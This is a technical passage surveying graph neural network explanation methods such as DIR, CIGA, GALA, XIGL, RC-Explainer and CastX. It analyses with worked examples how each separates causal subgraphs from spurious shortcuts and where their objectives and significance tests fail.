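DIR (discovering invariant rationales), the method of Wu and colleagues, creates artificial environments by pairing the selected part of each graph with the unselected parts of other graphs, so it does not require recorded environments. For example, a House on a ten-rung Ladder has 35 edges: six in the House, 28 in the Ladder and one that joins them. DIR processes this graph as follows.

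1. **Split the graph.** A GNN computes a vector $z_i$ for each node and scores each edge by $\sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$. On Spurious-Motif, DIR keeps the top quarter of the edges, here about nine. A perfect extractor would select the House and three edges that do not belong to it.
2. **Store the remainder.** The other 26 edges go into a memory bank with the remainders of other graphs.
3. **Make two predictions.** A second GNN encodes the selected part and a remainder separately. One output layer calculates class scores $\hat{y}_c$ from the selected part, and another calculates scores $\hat{y}_r$ from the remainder.
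4. **Combine them.** DIR pairs the selected part with a remainder from the bank and multiplies the scores class by class, $\hat{y} = \hat{y}_c \odot \sigma(\hat{y}_r)$. The label stays that of the graph from which the selected part came.
5. **Compare the losses.** For each remainder $r$, DIR calculates the average loss $L_r$ over the training graphs and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_r[L_r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_r[L_r]$$

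A separate loss trains the output layer for remainders to predict the label. This loss updates only that layer, so the layer can learn the shortcut without the extractor learning it too. For a new graph, DIR predicts from $\hat{y}_c$ alone.

The multiplication in step 4 does most of the work. Suppose the selected part gives "House" a score of 2 and the other two classes 0.5 each, and the remainder layer gives 2 to the partner of its base and −2 to the other classes:

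| Remainder comes from a | Multipliers for Cycle, House, Crane | Probability of "House" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| Ladder | 0.12, 0.88, 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Wheel | 0.12, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.12 |

The Tree and the Wheel point to the wrong class, so the selected part has to outweigh them. If its score for "House" rose from 2 to 8, the loss with the Wheel would fall to 0.70. Training therefore favours parts that give strong evidence for the label whatever the remainder is.

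The variance term contributes less than one might expect. In this example, the loss for a single House graph varies widely between remainders, but DIR averages over all graphs before it takes the variance. A Tree lowers the loss for Cycle graphs as much as a Ladder does for House graphs, so when the classes are equally common, each type of remainder has the same average loss of 0.85 and the variance is zero. Real remainders also differ in size and shape, so the term does not vanish in practice, but Wu and colleagues gave it a weight of only $\lambda = 0.01$ on Spurious-Motif.

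### How a wrong split can confirm itself

Wu and colleagues prove that the true causal part minimises their objective, provided that $S$ does not cause $C$ and that exactly one subgraph qualifies as causal. In the proof, the remainders are the true non-causal parts of the graphs, but in training they are whatever the extractor left out.

Suppose that at $b = 0.9$ the extractor starts with the reverse of the correct split, selecting nine Ladder edges and leaving the House in the remainder. DIR then pairs the Ladder edges with remainders that contain Cycles, Houses and Cranes, and labels every pair "House". This removes the causal relation between motif and label, which now match only a third of the time, as expected by chance. It preserves the spurious relation between base and label, which still match 90 per cent of the time.

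Chen, Bian and colleagues derive the same effect for graphs with a binary label. In their example, the causal piece disagrees with the label in 25 per cent of graphs and the spurious piece in 15 per cent. In the artificial data after a reversed split, these rates are 50 and 15 per cent, so the causal piece no longer helps predict the label.

The variance term does not distinguish the reversed split from the correct one, because a classifier that uses only the selected Ladder edges has the same loss for every remainder, just like one that uses only the House. The mean loss does differ. With error-free labels, the correct split allows a loss of zero, while the reversed split allows at best the loss of a classifier that uses only the base. The correct split is therefore still the best solution, but training may never reach it. This risk grows with the bias, because the base removes very little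 of the initial loss at $b = 0.5$ but nearly two thirds of it at $b = 0.9$.

With label errors, the objective can favour the wrong split. In the example from Chen, Bian and colleagues, the lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits with the causal piece and 0.61 bits with the spurious one, and the variance is zero in both cases.

DIR also has a problem when its split is partly wrong. If it selects the House and three Ladder edges, it keeps these nine edges together in every pair. No artificial environment separates the three Ladder edges from the House, so neither the mean nor the variance pushes the extractor to drop them.

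Wu and colleagues found that the split settles early in training. The variance term rose and then fell almost to zero. The share of correct edges improved quickly during the rise and slowly afterwards, and the parts selected midway through training closely resembled those selected at the end. They interpret this as a phase of choosing edges followed by a phase of fitting the classifier. It also means that later training would be unlikely to correct an early mistake.

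### DIR's scores and the collapse at high bias

Wu and colleagues reported test accuracy and the share of the five highest-scoring edges that belong to the motif. Miao and colleagues later ran DIR themselves and measured edge AUC. The rows marked "original" come from Wu and colleagues:

| | No bias | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN, accuracy, original | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
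| DIR without variance term, accuracy, original | 45.9% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| DIR, accuracy, original | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| DIR, motif share of top five edges, original | 25.7% | 25.5% | 24.7% | 19.2% |
| DIR, accuracy, later run | – | 45.5% | 41.1% | 37.6% |
| DIR, edge AUC, later run | – | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.491 |

DIR improved accuracy by four to six points over ordinary training. Most of the gain came from pairing the selected subgraphs with remainders from other graphs, and the variance term added between 0.7 and 2.8 points. No version reached 50 per cent accuracy on the three-class task. Even without bias, about three quarters of the top five edges lay outside the motif. Test graphs have 131 edges on average, compared with 35 in training. Keeping a quarter of them selects about 33 edges, of which only around six can belong to a House.

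The original results also depended on unbiased validation data. Wu and colleagues used accuracy on 3,000 validation graphs, in which base and motif were uncorrelated, to decide when to stop training and which model to keep. These graphs are in effect a second environment, which a user with only biased data would not have.

In the later run, edge AUC hardly changed between $b = 0.5$ and $b = 0.7$, then dropped to the level of random scoring at $b = 0.9$. The self-confirming split is an obvious possible cause, because the reward for relying on the base grows so much over that range. But a complete reversal should have lowered the score further, to about 0.37 if 33 base edges ranked first in a test graph of average size and the motif edges were scattered at random among the rest.

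Miao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.037 across the ten runs, so nearly every run ended close to the average of 0.491. If half the runs had scored 0.78 and the other half 0.20, the average would have been about the same, but the standard deviation would have been about 0.29. Perhaps the extractor ranked the motif first in some graphs and the base first in others, or assigned scores that had little to do with either.

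DIR's results on other datasets look more like reversals. On MUTAG its edge AUC averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.29, as we would expect if some runs found the right atoms and others the wrong ones. On MNIST-75sp, a dataset of graphs made from images of digits, it averaged 0.32, so edges outside the digit usually ranked above edges inside it. An extractor may be able to learn to select the background because the background also outlines the digit.

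The choice of network probably also matters. Miao and colleagues used GIN, whereas Wu and colleagues used a network that compares each node with its neighbours. With that network, the share of the top five edges that belong to the motif fell by only about a fifth between $b = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$. The two declines are not directly comparable because the measures differ, but this one does not suggest a collapse. Miao and colleagues think the difference in networks probably explains their slightly lower accuracies.

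Cai and colleagues list DIR's accuracies from the original paper and its edge AUCs from the later run in a single row, so the accuracy of 39.9 per cent and the edge AUC of 0.491 come from different networks. An experiment could test the suspected cause more directly by starting DIR from a correct split and from a reversed split at each bias, and recording whether training preserves each one.

Chen, Bian and colleagues tested artificial environments with GREA, a related method that combines selected parts and remainders in the same way. On their two-piece graphs, GREA scored 82.9 and 82.7 per cent when the causal piece was the better predictor, and 50.3 and 39.0 per cent when the spurious piece was. The same kind of extractor without artificial environments scored slightly higher in the first three cases and about the same in the fourth. Recombining the graphs therefore did not make up for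 the missing information.

### What CAL and CIGA assume instead

CAL, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2022, also exchanges remainders. Let $\hat{C}$ be the selected part, $R$ its own remainder and $R'$ a remainder from another graph. Tai and colleagues give a loss that, in this notation, is

$$\mathcal{L}(Y \mid \hat{C}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P(Y \mid R)\ \|\ \text{uniform}\right) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(Y \mid \hat{C} \cup R')$$

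where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The first and third terms require the selected part to predict the label, both alone and with a foreign remainder. They fit data in which only the causal part influences the label, which is DIR's assumption too. The third term also shares DIR's weakness, since the extractor's own split determines what CAL exchanges.

The second term adds the assumption that a correct remainder should give no information about the label. This is false in Spurious-Motif. At $b = 0.9$, a Ladder supports the prediction "House" with probability 0.9, and making that prediction from the remainder incurs a penalty of 1.02 bits. Training can avoid the penalty by ignoring the base, as intended, but it can also move base edges into the selected part, which makes the explanation worse. If the remainder has its own output layer, that layer can also satisfy the term by assigning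 each class a probability of one third for every graph, without affecting the split.

CIGA, the method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes no artificial combinations. It compares graphs that share a label and looks for the part that they have in common. According to Chen, Bian and colleagues, it maximises $I(\hat{C};Y)$ over the subgraphs that solve

$$\max_{|\hat{C}| \le s_c} I(\hat{C};\hat{C}' \mid Y)$$

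where $\hat{C}'$ is the part selected from another graph with the same label and $s_c$ is the size limit. Read literally, the formula does not distinguish between subgraphs. Two graphs drawn independently from the same class reveal nothing about each other beyond the label, so the quantity is always zero. In practice, CIGA uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of selected parts from the same class together.

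At $b = 0.9$, two graphs from the House class always share the House, but their bases are of the same type only 81.5 per cent of the time, so similarity within the class favours the motif. The guarantee depends on the causal part varying less within a class than the spurious part does. If label errors reduced the match between motif and label to 80 per cent while the base still matched the label in 90 per cent of graphs, two graphs with the same label would share a motif 66 per cent of the time and a base 81.5 per cent of the time, and CIGA would favour the base.

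DisC makes the opposite assumption. It treats the part of each graph that a network learns most easily as spurious and keeps the rest. Since pooled data may not show which assumption is true, Chen, Bian and colleagues proposed GALA to cover both cases. GALA first trains an ordinary GNN as an assistant and splits the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. It then learns similar representations for the selected parts of graphs that have the same label but come from different groups.

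If the assistant relies on the base, a House on a Ladder falls into the "correct" group and a House on a Tree into the "wrong" group. The House is what they have in common. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the same test graphs as before:

| Causal piece matches label | Other piece matches label | CAL | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 73% | 77.0 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 87% | 80% | 63.0 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
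| 87% | 93% | 51.6 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| 80% | 93% | 46.2 | 43.6 | 72.5 |

CIGA came close to the best achievable accuracy where its condition held and lost at least 25 points where the condition failed. CAL did no better than an ordinary GNN in the first row and scored 13 points lower than one in the second, with large differences between runs.

GALA scores well, but the two worlds with the nitro group and chlorine show that it cannot succeed in general. The assistant would receive the same pooled data in both worlds and divide them the same way, so GALA would select the same piece. The theorem behind GALA assumes that the division makes the spurious parts of the two groups unrelated, which can hold in only one of the worlds. Something else must have helped in the experiment, perhaps a difference in how easily the assistant learned the pieces, or the choice of settings.

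On real data the advantage is smaller. Across six tests of drug affinity and one of sentiment, GALA averaged 74.3 per cent, CIGA 72.5, CAL and ordinary training 72.1, and GREA 69.4. The reference for the best achievable result averaged 87.9. GALA's lead was large only on images of digits with planted colours, where it scored 68.9 per cent and ordinary training 21.6. (All of these are scores for predictions on shifted data, so they measure the quality of the selected edges only indirectly.)

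### Asking an expert which nodes should count

At $b = 1$, when Houses and Ladders always occur together, a person who marks the House in a single graph provides information that no number of unmarked graphs contains. Younesian and colleagues collect such markings in XIGL, the repair procedure described earlier, which adds the penalty

$$\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

to the classification loss, where $e_j$ is 1 for a node that the expert marks as relevant and 0 for an irrelevant one, and $s_j$ measures how strongly the GNN's output responds to node $j$. If one coloured shortcut node has a response of 3 and four motif nodes have a response of 1 each, the penalty is 9/13, or 0.69. Dividing by the total prevents the GNN from escaping the penalty by making all its responses equally small.

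Younesian and colleagues point out that an expert may recognise an obvious shortcut without knowing the true mechanism. For instance, a chemist who knows one laboratory's habits could mark chlorine as irrelevant even if she has no idea which atoms cause mutations.

Marking thousands of graphs takes a lot of work, so XIGL collects markings in rounds and selects the graphs for each round. These can be the graphs with the least certain predictions, those where the GNN's responses are spread most evenly over the nodes, or those where the responses are most concentrated. The last strategy is based on the suspicion that a GNN's responses concentrate on simple shortcuts.

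The more realistic of the two tests used CPatchMNIST, in which graphs represent images of digits. In the training images, the colour of two corner patches reveals the digit, and in the test images the colours are random. On this dataset XIGL requested markings for 50 graphs in each of ten rounds. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| GNN | No markings | All training graphs marked | Limited budget, random choice | Limited budget, most concentrated responses |
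|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.3 | 30.6 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| GIN | 0.2 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 31.5 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| GAT | 22.6 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

GIN accounts for most of the average gain. Without markings, its accuracy was far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that it relied on the colours and that they nearly always indicated the wrong digit. Full marking raised the accuracy of GCN and GAT by only three to four points and slightly lowered that of GraphSAGE. No combination got more than about a third of the digits right, so the networks still recognised digits poorly with the shortcut removed.

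On average, the strategy based on concentrated responses did about as well as random choice, although Younesian and colleagues consider it the most consistent. Averaged over the four GNNs, it reached 28.3 per cent on CPatchMNIST, compared with 28.0 for random choice. On the random graphs with coloured nodes, where the budget was five graphs in each of 20 rounds, it averaged 59.3 per cent and random choice 59.9. Choosing the graphs with the least certain predictions did better on the random graphs, at 63.0 per cent, but worse on CPatchMNIST, at 24.3.

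They also describe the gap between a limited budget and full marking as relatively small. On the coloured graphs, the two results are not directly comparable because each training graph had one shortcut node in the full-marking test but between one and 25 in the limited-budget test. There is also no result without markings for the limited-budget test, so its scores do not show how much the roughly 100 marked graphs improved accuracy.

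## Measuring the effect of each edge

To find out whether a frozen GNN uses a particular bond, an experimenter can remove that bond and run the GNN again. The causal effect of an edge $e$ on the model's output is the change that results when the rest of the graph stays the same:

$$\Delta_e = f(G) - f(G \setminus e)$$

Here $f$ is the GNN's probability or score for the class it predicted on the full graph. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, call this quantity occlusion and treat it as the simplest of the methods that perturb the graph. (In a GCN, its value also depends on whether "remove" means deleting the edge or suppressing its message, as Di Mauro and colleagues showed.)

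In the toy GNN, removing one N–O bond from nitropropane lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.95 to 0.27, so the bond has an effect of 0.68. The C3–N bond has an effect of 0.

The experimenter sets the input directly, so correlations in the dataset cannot distort this measurement. But it covers only the edge's effect on the GNN. To measure the edge's effect on the true label, somebody would have to make the altered molecule and test it on bacteria. Measured effects can therefore identify edges that are spurious for the model, but not for the task.

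### Edges that act together

Removing edges one at a time gives misleading results when edges depend on each other. Consider two GNNs that respond to the edges $a$ and $b$ in different ways:

| Edges present | Output of a GNN that needs either edge | Output of a GNN that needs both edges |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| only $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| only $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one GNN outputs 1 if either of two edges is present, another outputs 1 only if both are, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Removing both edges together changes the output of either GNN by 1. In the first GNN, removing just one edge changes nothing, so both edges get an effect of 0 and look irrelevant. In the second, removing either edge changes the output by 1, so each edge gets an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, twice the total change, and keeping only one of the edges gives an output of 0.

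The toy GNN shows extreme redundancy for 1,3-dinitropropane, which has a nitro group at each end of its carbon chain. With four oxygen messages, the probability of "mutagenic" is 0.99998, and it stays above 0.999 when any one N–O bond is removed. Each of the molecule's eight bonds therefore has an effect below 0.001, yet removing all four N–O bonds together lowers the probability to 0.007.

Message passing also creates pairs of edges that matter only together. In a two-layer GNN, information from an oxygen atom reaches a carbon two bonds away only if both bonds are present. He et al. prove that the effects of edges in a linear GNN add up exactly if one measures each effect within a single layer. Removing an edge from the graph affects every layer, so the effects of removing whole edges need not add up, even in a linear GNN.

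### Gem and OrphicX

Gem, the method of Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, scores each edge by a single removal. Its score is the increase in the GNN's loss:

$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}\left(y, f(G \setminus e)\right) - \mathcal{L}\left(y, f(G)\right)$$

Gem keeps the $K$ edges with the highest scores and trains a second network to reproduce these selections. The trained network can explain a new graph in about half a millisecond, whereas GNNExplainer took 265 milliseconds on one synthetic dataset. On MUTAG, Gem's explanations reproduced the prediction about as often as GNNExplainer's with 15 bonds (66 against 67 per cent) and more often with 25 bonds (82 against 76 per cent).

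In the formula, $y$ is the true label, which matters when the GNN is wrong. If the toy GNN predicts with probability 0.95 that a harmless molecule is mutagenic, removing an N–O bond reduces the loss from 3.05 to 0.31. That bond helped cause the mistake, but it gets a score of −2.74 and ranks below C3–N, which the GNN does not use.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of edges are not independent. To compensate, they add rules about the shape of the explanation, such as requiring the selected bonds of a molecule to be connected. Requiring connected bonds can introduce edges that are spurious for the model. For example, an explanation that contains both nitro groups of 1,3-dinitropropane must also include the four bonds between them, none of which affects the toy GNN.

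OrphicX, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, introduced partly in response to Gem's assumption of independence, does not remove individual edges. It compresses the graph into a set of latent features, numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct the graph. It divides these into causal features $Z_c$ and spurious features $Z_s$, and trains them so that changes in $Z_c$ have a large influence on the GNN's prediction. To estimate this influence, OrphicX holds $Z_c$ fixed while it draws node attributes $X$ from other graphs:

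$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\,P(X)$$

The notation $do(Z_c)$ means that the experimenter sets the value of $Z_c$ instead of observing it. Averaging over $X$ prevents a correlation between the attributes and $Z_c$ from being mistaken for an effect of $Z_c$. The decoder then converts $Z_c$ into an edge mask.

OrphicX separated causal from spurious features to some extent on MUTAG. Strong noise in the causal features lowered the GNN's accuracy from 93.5 to 82.6 per cent, whereas the same noise in the spurious features lowered it only to 92.6 per cent. Across five explanation sizes, OrphicX preserved between 71 and 83 per cent of the GNN's predictions, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for Gem. It also had a higher edge AUC than Gem, whose selection step may break up the motifs, according to Lin and colleagues. However, OrphicX measures the influence of latent features. Its decoder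 scores each bond, but the procedure does not test the effect of removing that bond alone.

### Adding edges in sequence

RC-Explainer measures the effect of an edge in combination with edges it has already selected. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, start with an empty subgraph and add one edge at a time. If $S$ is the current selection, the effect of adding $e$ is

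$$A(e \mid S) = P(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\log\frac{P(\hat{y} \mid S \cup \{e\})}{P(\hat{y} \mid S)}$$

For nitropropane, adding the first N–O bond raises the toy GNN's probability from 0.007 to 0.27, an effect of 3.5. Adding the second raises it to 0.95, an effect of 1.2. The C3–N bond has an effect of 0 regardless of when it is added.

Trying every remaining edge at every step would be slow, so RC-Explainer learns to choose by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes decisions and adjusts them according to a reward. The procedure is:

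1. A separate GNN computes a vector for each edge that is still available and for the current subgraph.
2. A policy network turns these vectors into a probability for each edge and draws one edge at random.
3. The frozen GNN predicts from the enlarged subgraph. The reward is $A(e \mid S)$ plus 1 if the GNN predicts its original class, or minus 1 if it does not.
4. Training makes choices with high rewards more likely, across all the training graphs.

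In one molecule from Mutagenicity (called MUTAG in other papers), a single N=O bond gave a probability of 0.72 and two gave 0.95. An N–C bond gave 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised this only to 0.35. Completing the nitro group therefore raised the probability more than adding the carbon–carbon bond did.

RC-Explainer's subgraphs kept only 10 per cent of the edges and reproduced 98.6 per cent of the GNN's predictions on this dataset. At the same size, CXPlain, which estimates the effect of removing one edge at a time, reproduced 86.8 per cent, and PGExplainer reproduced 67.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also average this score over explanation sizes from 10 to 100 per cent of the edges and call the result ACC-AUC. RC-Explainer scored 0.964 on this measure, and PGExplainer scored 0.899.

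To check whether the explanations depend on what the GNN has learned, they compared edge scores for the trained GNN with those for a GNN with random parameters. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.25 on Mutagenicity and 0.47 on a dataset of Reddit discussions. The graph alone may therefore have some influence on the scores, particularly on Reddit.

Adding edges one at a time handles redundancy better than removing single edges. If either $a$ or $b$ is enough, the edge added first gets the credit, and the explanation contains at least one of them. Sequential addition works less well when the GNN needs both edges, because the first has no effect on its own. RC-Explainer's training formula weights each choice by its immediate reward, so the first edge gets no credit for the later effect of adding the second. The nitro group is an easier case because one N=O bond already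 has a considerable effect.

In *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, Behnam and Wang (2024) argue that Gem, OrphicX and RC-Explainer are inspired by causality but do not provide causal explanations. Their method, CXGNN, trains a small causal model of each node and its neighbourhood, then returns the neighbourhood with the best score. On synthetic trees with a house attached, it found exactly the right nodes in 99.4 per cent of graphs, compared with 1.4 per cent for OrphicX and none for RC-Explainer. However, RC-Explainer did find every node of the house and failed only because it also returned others. A more serious problem is that CXGNN trains on node labels, which in these synthetic graphs indicate which nodes belong to the house, so its success may reflect access to the answer. Its training formula also does not measure how the frozen GNN responds to a missing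 edge, so CXGNN provides little evidence about what that GNN uses.

### How CastX prunes a graph

CastX (AAAI 2026) starts with the full graph and removes edges. Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that an effect measured on one graph is too sensitive to that graph's details, so they average it over perturbed copies, made by randomly removing and adding a few edges while preserving properties such as connectivity. They tried up to 30 copies per graph, kept each edge with probability 0.8 or 0.9, and set the maximum number of added edges between one and three.

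For copies $G_1, \dots, G_n$, the average effect of removing $e$ is

$$\text{CATE}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\hat{y} \mid G_i)\,\log\frac{P(\hat{y} \mid G_i \setminus e)}{P(\hat{y} \mid G_i)}$$

CATE stands for conditional average treatment effect, a term from the analysis of experiments. A value near zero means the edge makes little difference on average, and a negative value means removing it reduces support for the prediction.

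A policy network similar to RC-Explainer's chooses which edge to remove next. Its reward is the average effect minus a penalty for variation between the copies, plus 1 if the GNN predicts the right label from the remaining graph or minus 1 if it does not. Training also counts the rewards of later steps toward each removal.

CastX then tests each edge for statistical significance:

1. Run the GNN on each copy with the edge and without it.
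2. Calculate the difference between the two average outputs.
3. Mix all the outputs, divide them at random into two groups of equal size, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of random divisions in which the difference is at least as large as the original one. Keep the edge if $p < 0.1$ and remove it otherwise.

This is a permutation test, which estimates how often a difference this large would arise if the outputs were unrelated to whether the graph contained the edge.

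Yu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a molecule that the GNN classifies as mutagenic. Removing a certain C–C bond has an effect of 0.35 (stated as a positive number), which would place the bond in the explanation. The average effect over the perturbed copies is only 0.03, with $p = 0.5$, so CastX removes the bond from the explanation, leaving two nitro groups.

They also follow the pruning step by step in another molecule. Based on their p-values, CastX removes two C–H bonds (0.62 and 0.78), a C–C bond (0.50) and a C–N bond (0.12), and keeps an O–N bond (0.076).

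### CastX's results

The comparison uses Mutagenicity, REDDIT-5K (graphs of online discussions) and Visual Genome (graphs of the objects in photographs). All scores are shares of predictions that the selected edges reproduce, either averaged over all explanation sizes or with 20 per cent of the edges:

| Method | Mutagenicity, average | REDDIT-5K, average | Visual Genome, average | Mutagenicity, 20% | REDDIT-5K, 20% | Visual Genome, 20% |
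|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| PGExplainer | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Gem | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| OrphicX | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| CiRLExplainer | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| CastX without averaging | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
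| CastX | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

CastX has the highest score in every column, but often by a small margin. Yu and colleagues report gains of 10.92 per cent on Mutagenicity and 17.03 per cent on REDDIT-5K with 20 per cent of the edges. These figures are close to CastX's lead over the *average* of the six competing methods. Its lead over the best competitor is 3 points on Mutagenicity and 1 point on REDDIT-5K.

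The ranking also depends on who ran the experiment. RC-Explainer's average on Mutagenicity is 0.91 here but 0.964 in its own paper, which is higher than CastX's 0.95. The two papers split the data differently, and their GNNs may differ too. Still, the gap between RC-Explainer's two averages is larger than CastX's lead over it here.

The variant without averaging measures effects only on the original graph. Averaging over copies raised the score from 0.93 to 0.95 on Mutagenicity, and by 0.03 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. The table gives means of five runs without their spread, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to chance. No variant omits only the permutation test, so its own contribution is unknown.

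A separate measure, contrastivity, correlates the edge scores for the predicted class with those for another class, and a lower correlation is better. Averaging lowered the correlation from 0.30 to 0.16 on Mutagenicity. The explanations therefore became more specific to the predicted class, but this does not establish that the GNN uses the selected edges.

### Does a small average effect make an edge spurious?

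Yu and colleagues do not discuss the following problems with CastX. Wang and colleagues acknowledge one of them, the problem of unfamiliar inputs, in RC-Explainer. The others are inferences from CastX's formulas and numbers, not published criticisms.

The C–C bond in the first example has an effect of 0.35 in the molecule being explained. A frozen GNN normally gives the same output for the same graph, so this value contains no sampling error. The average of 0.03 measures how much the bond matters across variants of the molecule. It could mean that the effect is about 0.03 in every variant, or that it is 0.3 in one variant out of ten and zero in the others. In the second case, the GNN uses the bond in some contexts, possibly including the original molecule.

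The theoretical argument for averaging divides the prediction into a part that depends on a stable pattern shared by all the graphs and random variation that averages out. Any effect that an edge outside the stable pattern has on a single graph's prediction is therefore noise by definition. This assumes that the GNN does not rely on such edges, but the explanation is supposed to show whether it does.

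Averaging also reduces variation less than the argument suggests. If the effects in the copies have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the correlation between copies is $\rho = 0.5$, ten copies reduce the variance to 55 per cent of its original value and 30 copies reduce it to 52 per cent. It can never fall below 50 per cent, however many copies are used. A substantial correlation seems likely because the copies share most of their edges.

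The copies may also be unlike anything in the training data. Adding random bonds to a molecule can give a carbon atom five neighbours, which no real molecule in the dataset is likely to have. Wang and colleagues show two cases from Visual Genome where RC-Explainer failed. In both, one well-chosen edge almost recovered the prediction, but RC-Explainer then added an edge disconnected from it. They suggest that such unnatural subgraphs explain why accuracy dropped steeply as the explanation grew from 10 to 20 per cent of the edges. CastX begins with nearly whole graphs, which reduces this problem at first, but its later steps and its accuracy scores also use small fragments.

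### What the permutation test can miss

CastX removes an edge when its p-value is above 0.1, which treats the edge's effect as zero. But a p-value above 0.1 means only that the test did not find convincing evidence of an effect, not that there is none. With a threshold of 0.15, CastX would have kept the C–N bond, which has $p = 0.12$.

The test is also weaker than it needs to be because it ignores which outputs belong to the same copy. Suppose the GNN gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55 for five copies, and removing a bond lowers each by exactly 0.05. There are 252 ways to divide the ten values into two groups of five, and 174 of them give a difference in averages of at least 0.05. The p-value is 0.69, so CastX would remove the bond even though it affects every copy. A paired test instead uses the five changes and randomly reverses their signs. Only two of the 32 combinations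 of signs give an average change as large as the original, so $p = 0.06$ and the bond stays.

Redundant edges are also hard to detect, although averaging over copies helps. Suppose the GNN outputs 1 if either $a$ or $b$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is missing from three of 30 copies. Removing $a$ changes the output from 1 to 0 in those three copies, so the average change is 0.1, whereas removing $a$ from the original graph would change nothing. But the permutation test gives $p = 0.24$, so CastX still rejects $a$. If CastX tests $b$ while $a$ is still present, it can reject both edges. If it tests again after each removal, it should keep whichever edge is left, and the order of removal determines which one the user sees.

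CastX tests each edge separately, so a molecule with 31 bonds needs 31 tests. At a threshold of 0.1, about three bonds could pass by chance even if none had a real average effect. The actual number is probably lower, because ignoring the pairs makes the test conservative and an edge that never changes the output always gets $p = 1$. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.003. The O–N bond with $p = 0.076$, which CastX keeps as part of a nitro group, would then fail. Yu and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests, but Di Mauro and colleagues applied one to the p-values when they compared edge removals.

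### Scores that reward predictive fidelity

CastX's reward combines the measured effect of an edge with a bonus or penalty for whether the remaining graph still gives the right prediction. In the step-by-step example, the average effects with their variance penalty lie between −0.001 and −0.06, while the bonus or penalty is 1. The bonus or penalty therefore influences the reward much more than the measured effect does, at least when a removal changes the prediction. The formula also uses the symbol for the true label instead of the one for the GNN's prediction. Taken literally, it rewards CastX for finding edges that correct the GNN's mistakes rather than edges that explain them.

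The main score in the table, like the bonus, measures whether the selected edges alone produce the right class. A subgraph that is spurious through masking can pass this test. Almost any small fragment of a non-mutagenic molecule can also pass if the GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" whenever it finds no nitro group. The toy GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" with a probability of 0.993 even when no bonds are left. For non-mutagenic molecules, CastX and RC-Explainer both highlight C–H bonds. Yu and colleagues consider this chemically reasonable, but the GNN may not use those bonds.

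Yu and colleagues report no edge AUC, but they ran one test with 10 per cent random edges added to each graph and another with 10 per cent of the edges removed. On Visual Genome, CastX's average score fell by about 1 per cent in both tests, compared with 3.5 and 5.2 per cent for the other methods. These scores show that the selected edges still predicted well, but not whether CastX filters out the random edges. Yu and colleagues knew which edges they had added, so they could have checked this by counting how many ended up in the explanation.

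### A shortcut that the GNN really uses

RC-Explainer and CastX are both presented as ways to separate causal edges from spurious correlations. Yu and colleagues describe the C–C bond as spuriously correlated with mutagenicity, and Wang and colleagues say the same of the N–C bond. But both methods query only the GNN, so if the GNN had learned to rely on the N–C bond, that bond would count as causal in an accurate measurement.

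Suppose a GNN trained on Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$ classifies graphs by their bases, and CastX explains its prediction for a House on a Ladder. Removing an edge of the House has no effect in any copy, so CastX should remove the whole motif. Removing one edge of the Ladder may also have little effect at first, because the rest is still recognisable. As the Ladder shrinks, each further removal becomes more likely to change the prediction, and if it tests enough copies, CastX should eventually keep the edges that are left.

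The reward for correct predictions does not prevent this, even if it uses the true label, because the base indicates the right class in 90 per cent of the training graphs. More copies or a better significance test would only make the Ladder edges more certain to stay. The explanation would then contain part of the Ladder and none of the House. An auditor needs to see this, but it would mislead someone looking for the cause of the label.

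## Running the extractor more than once

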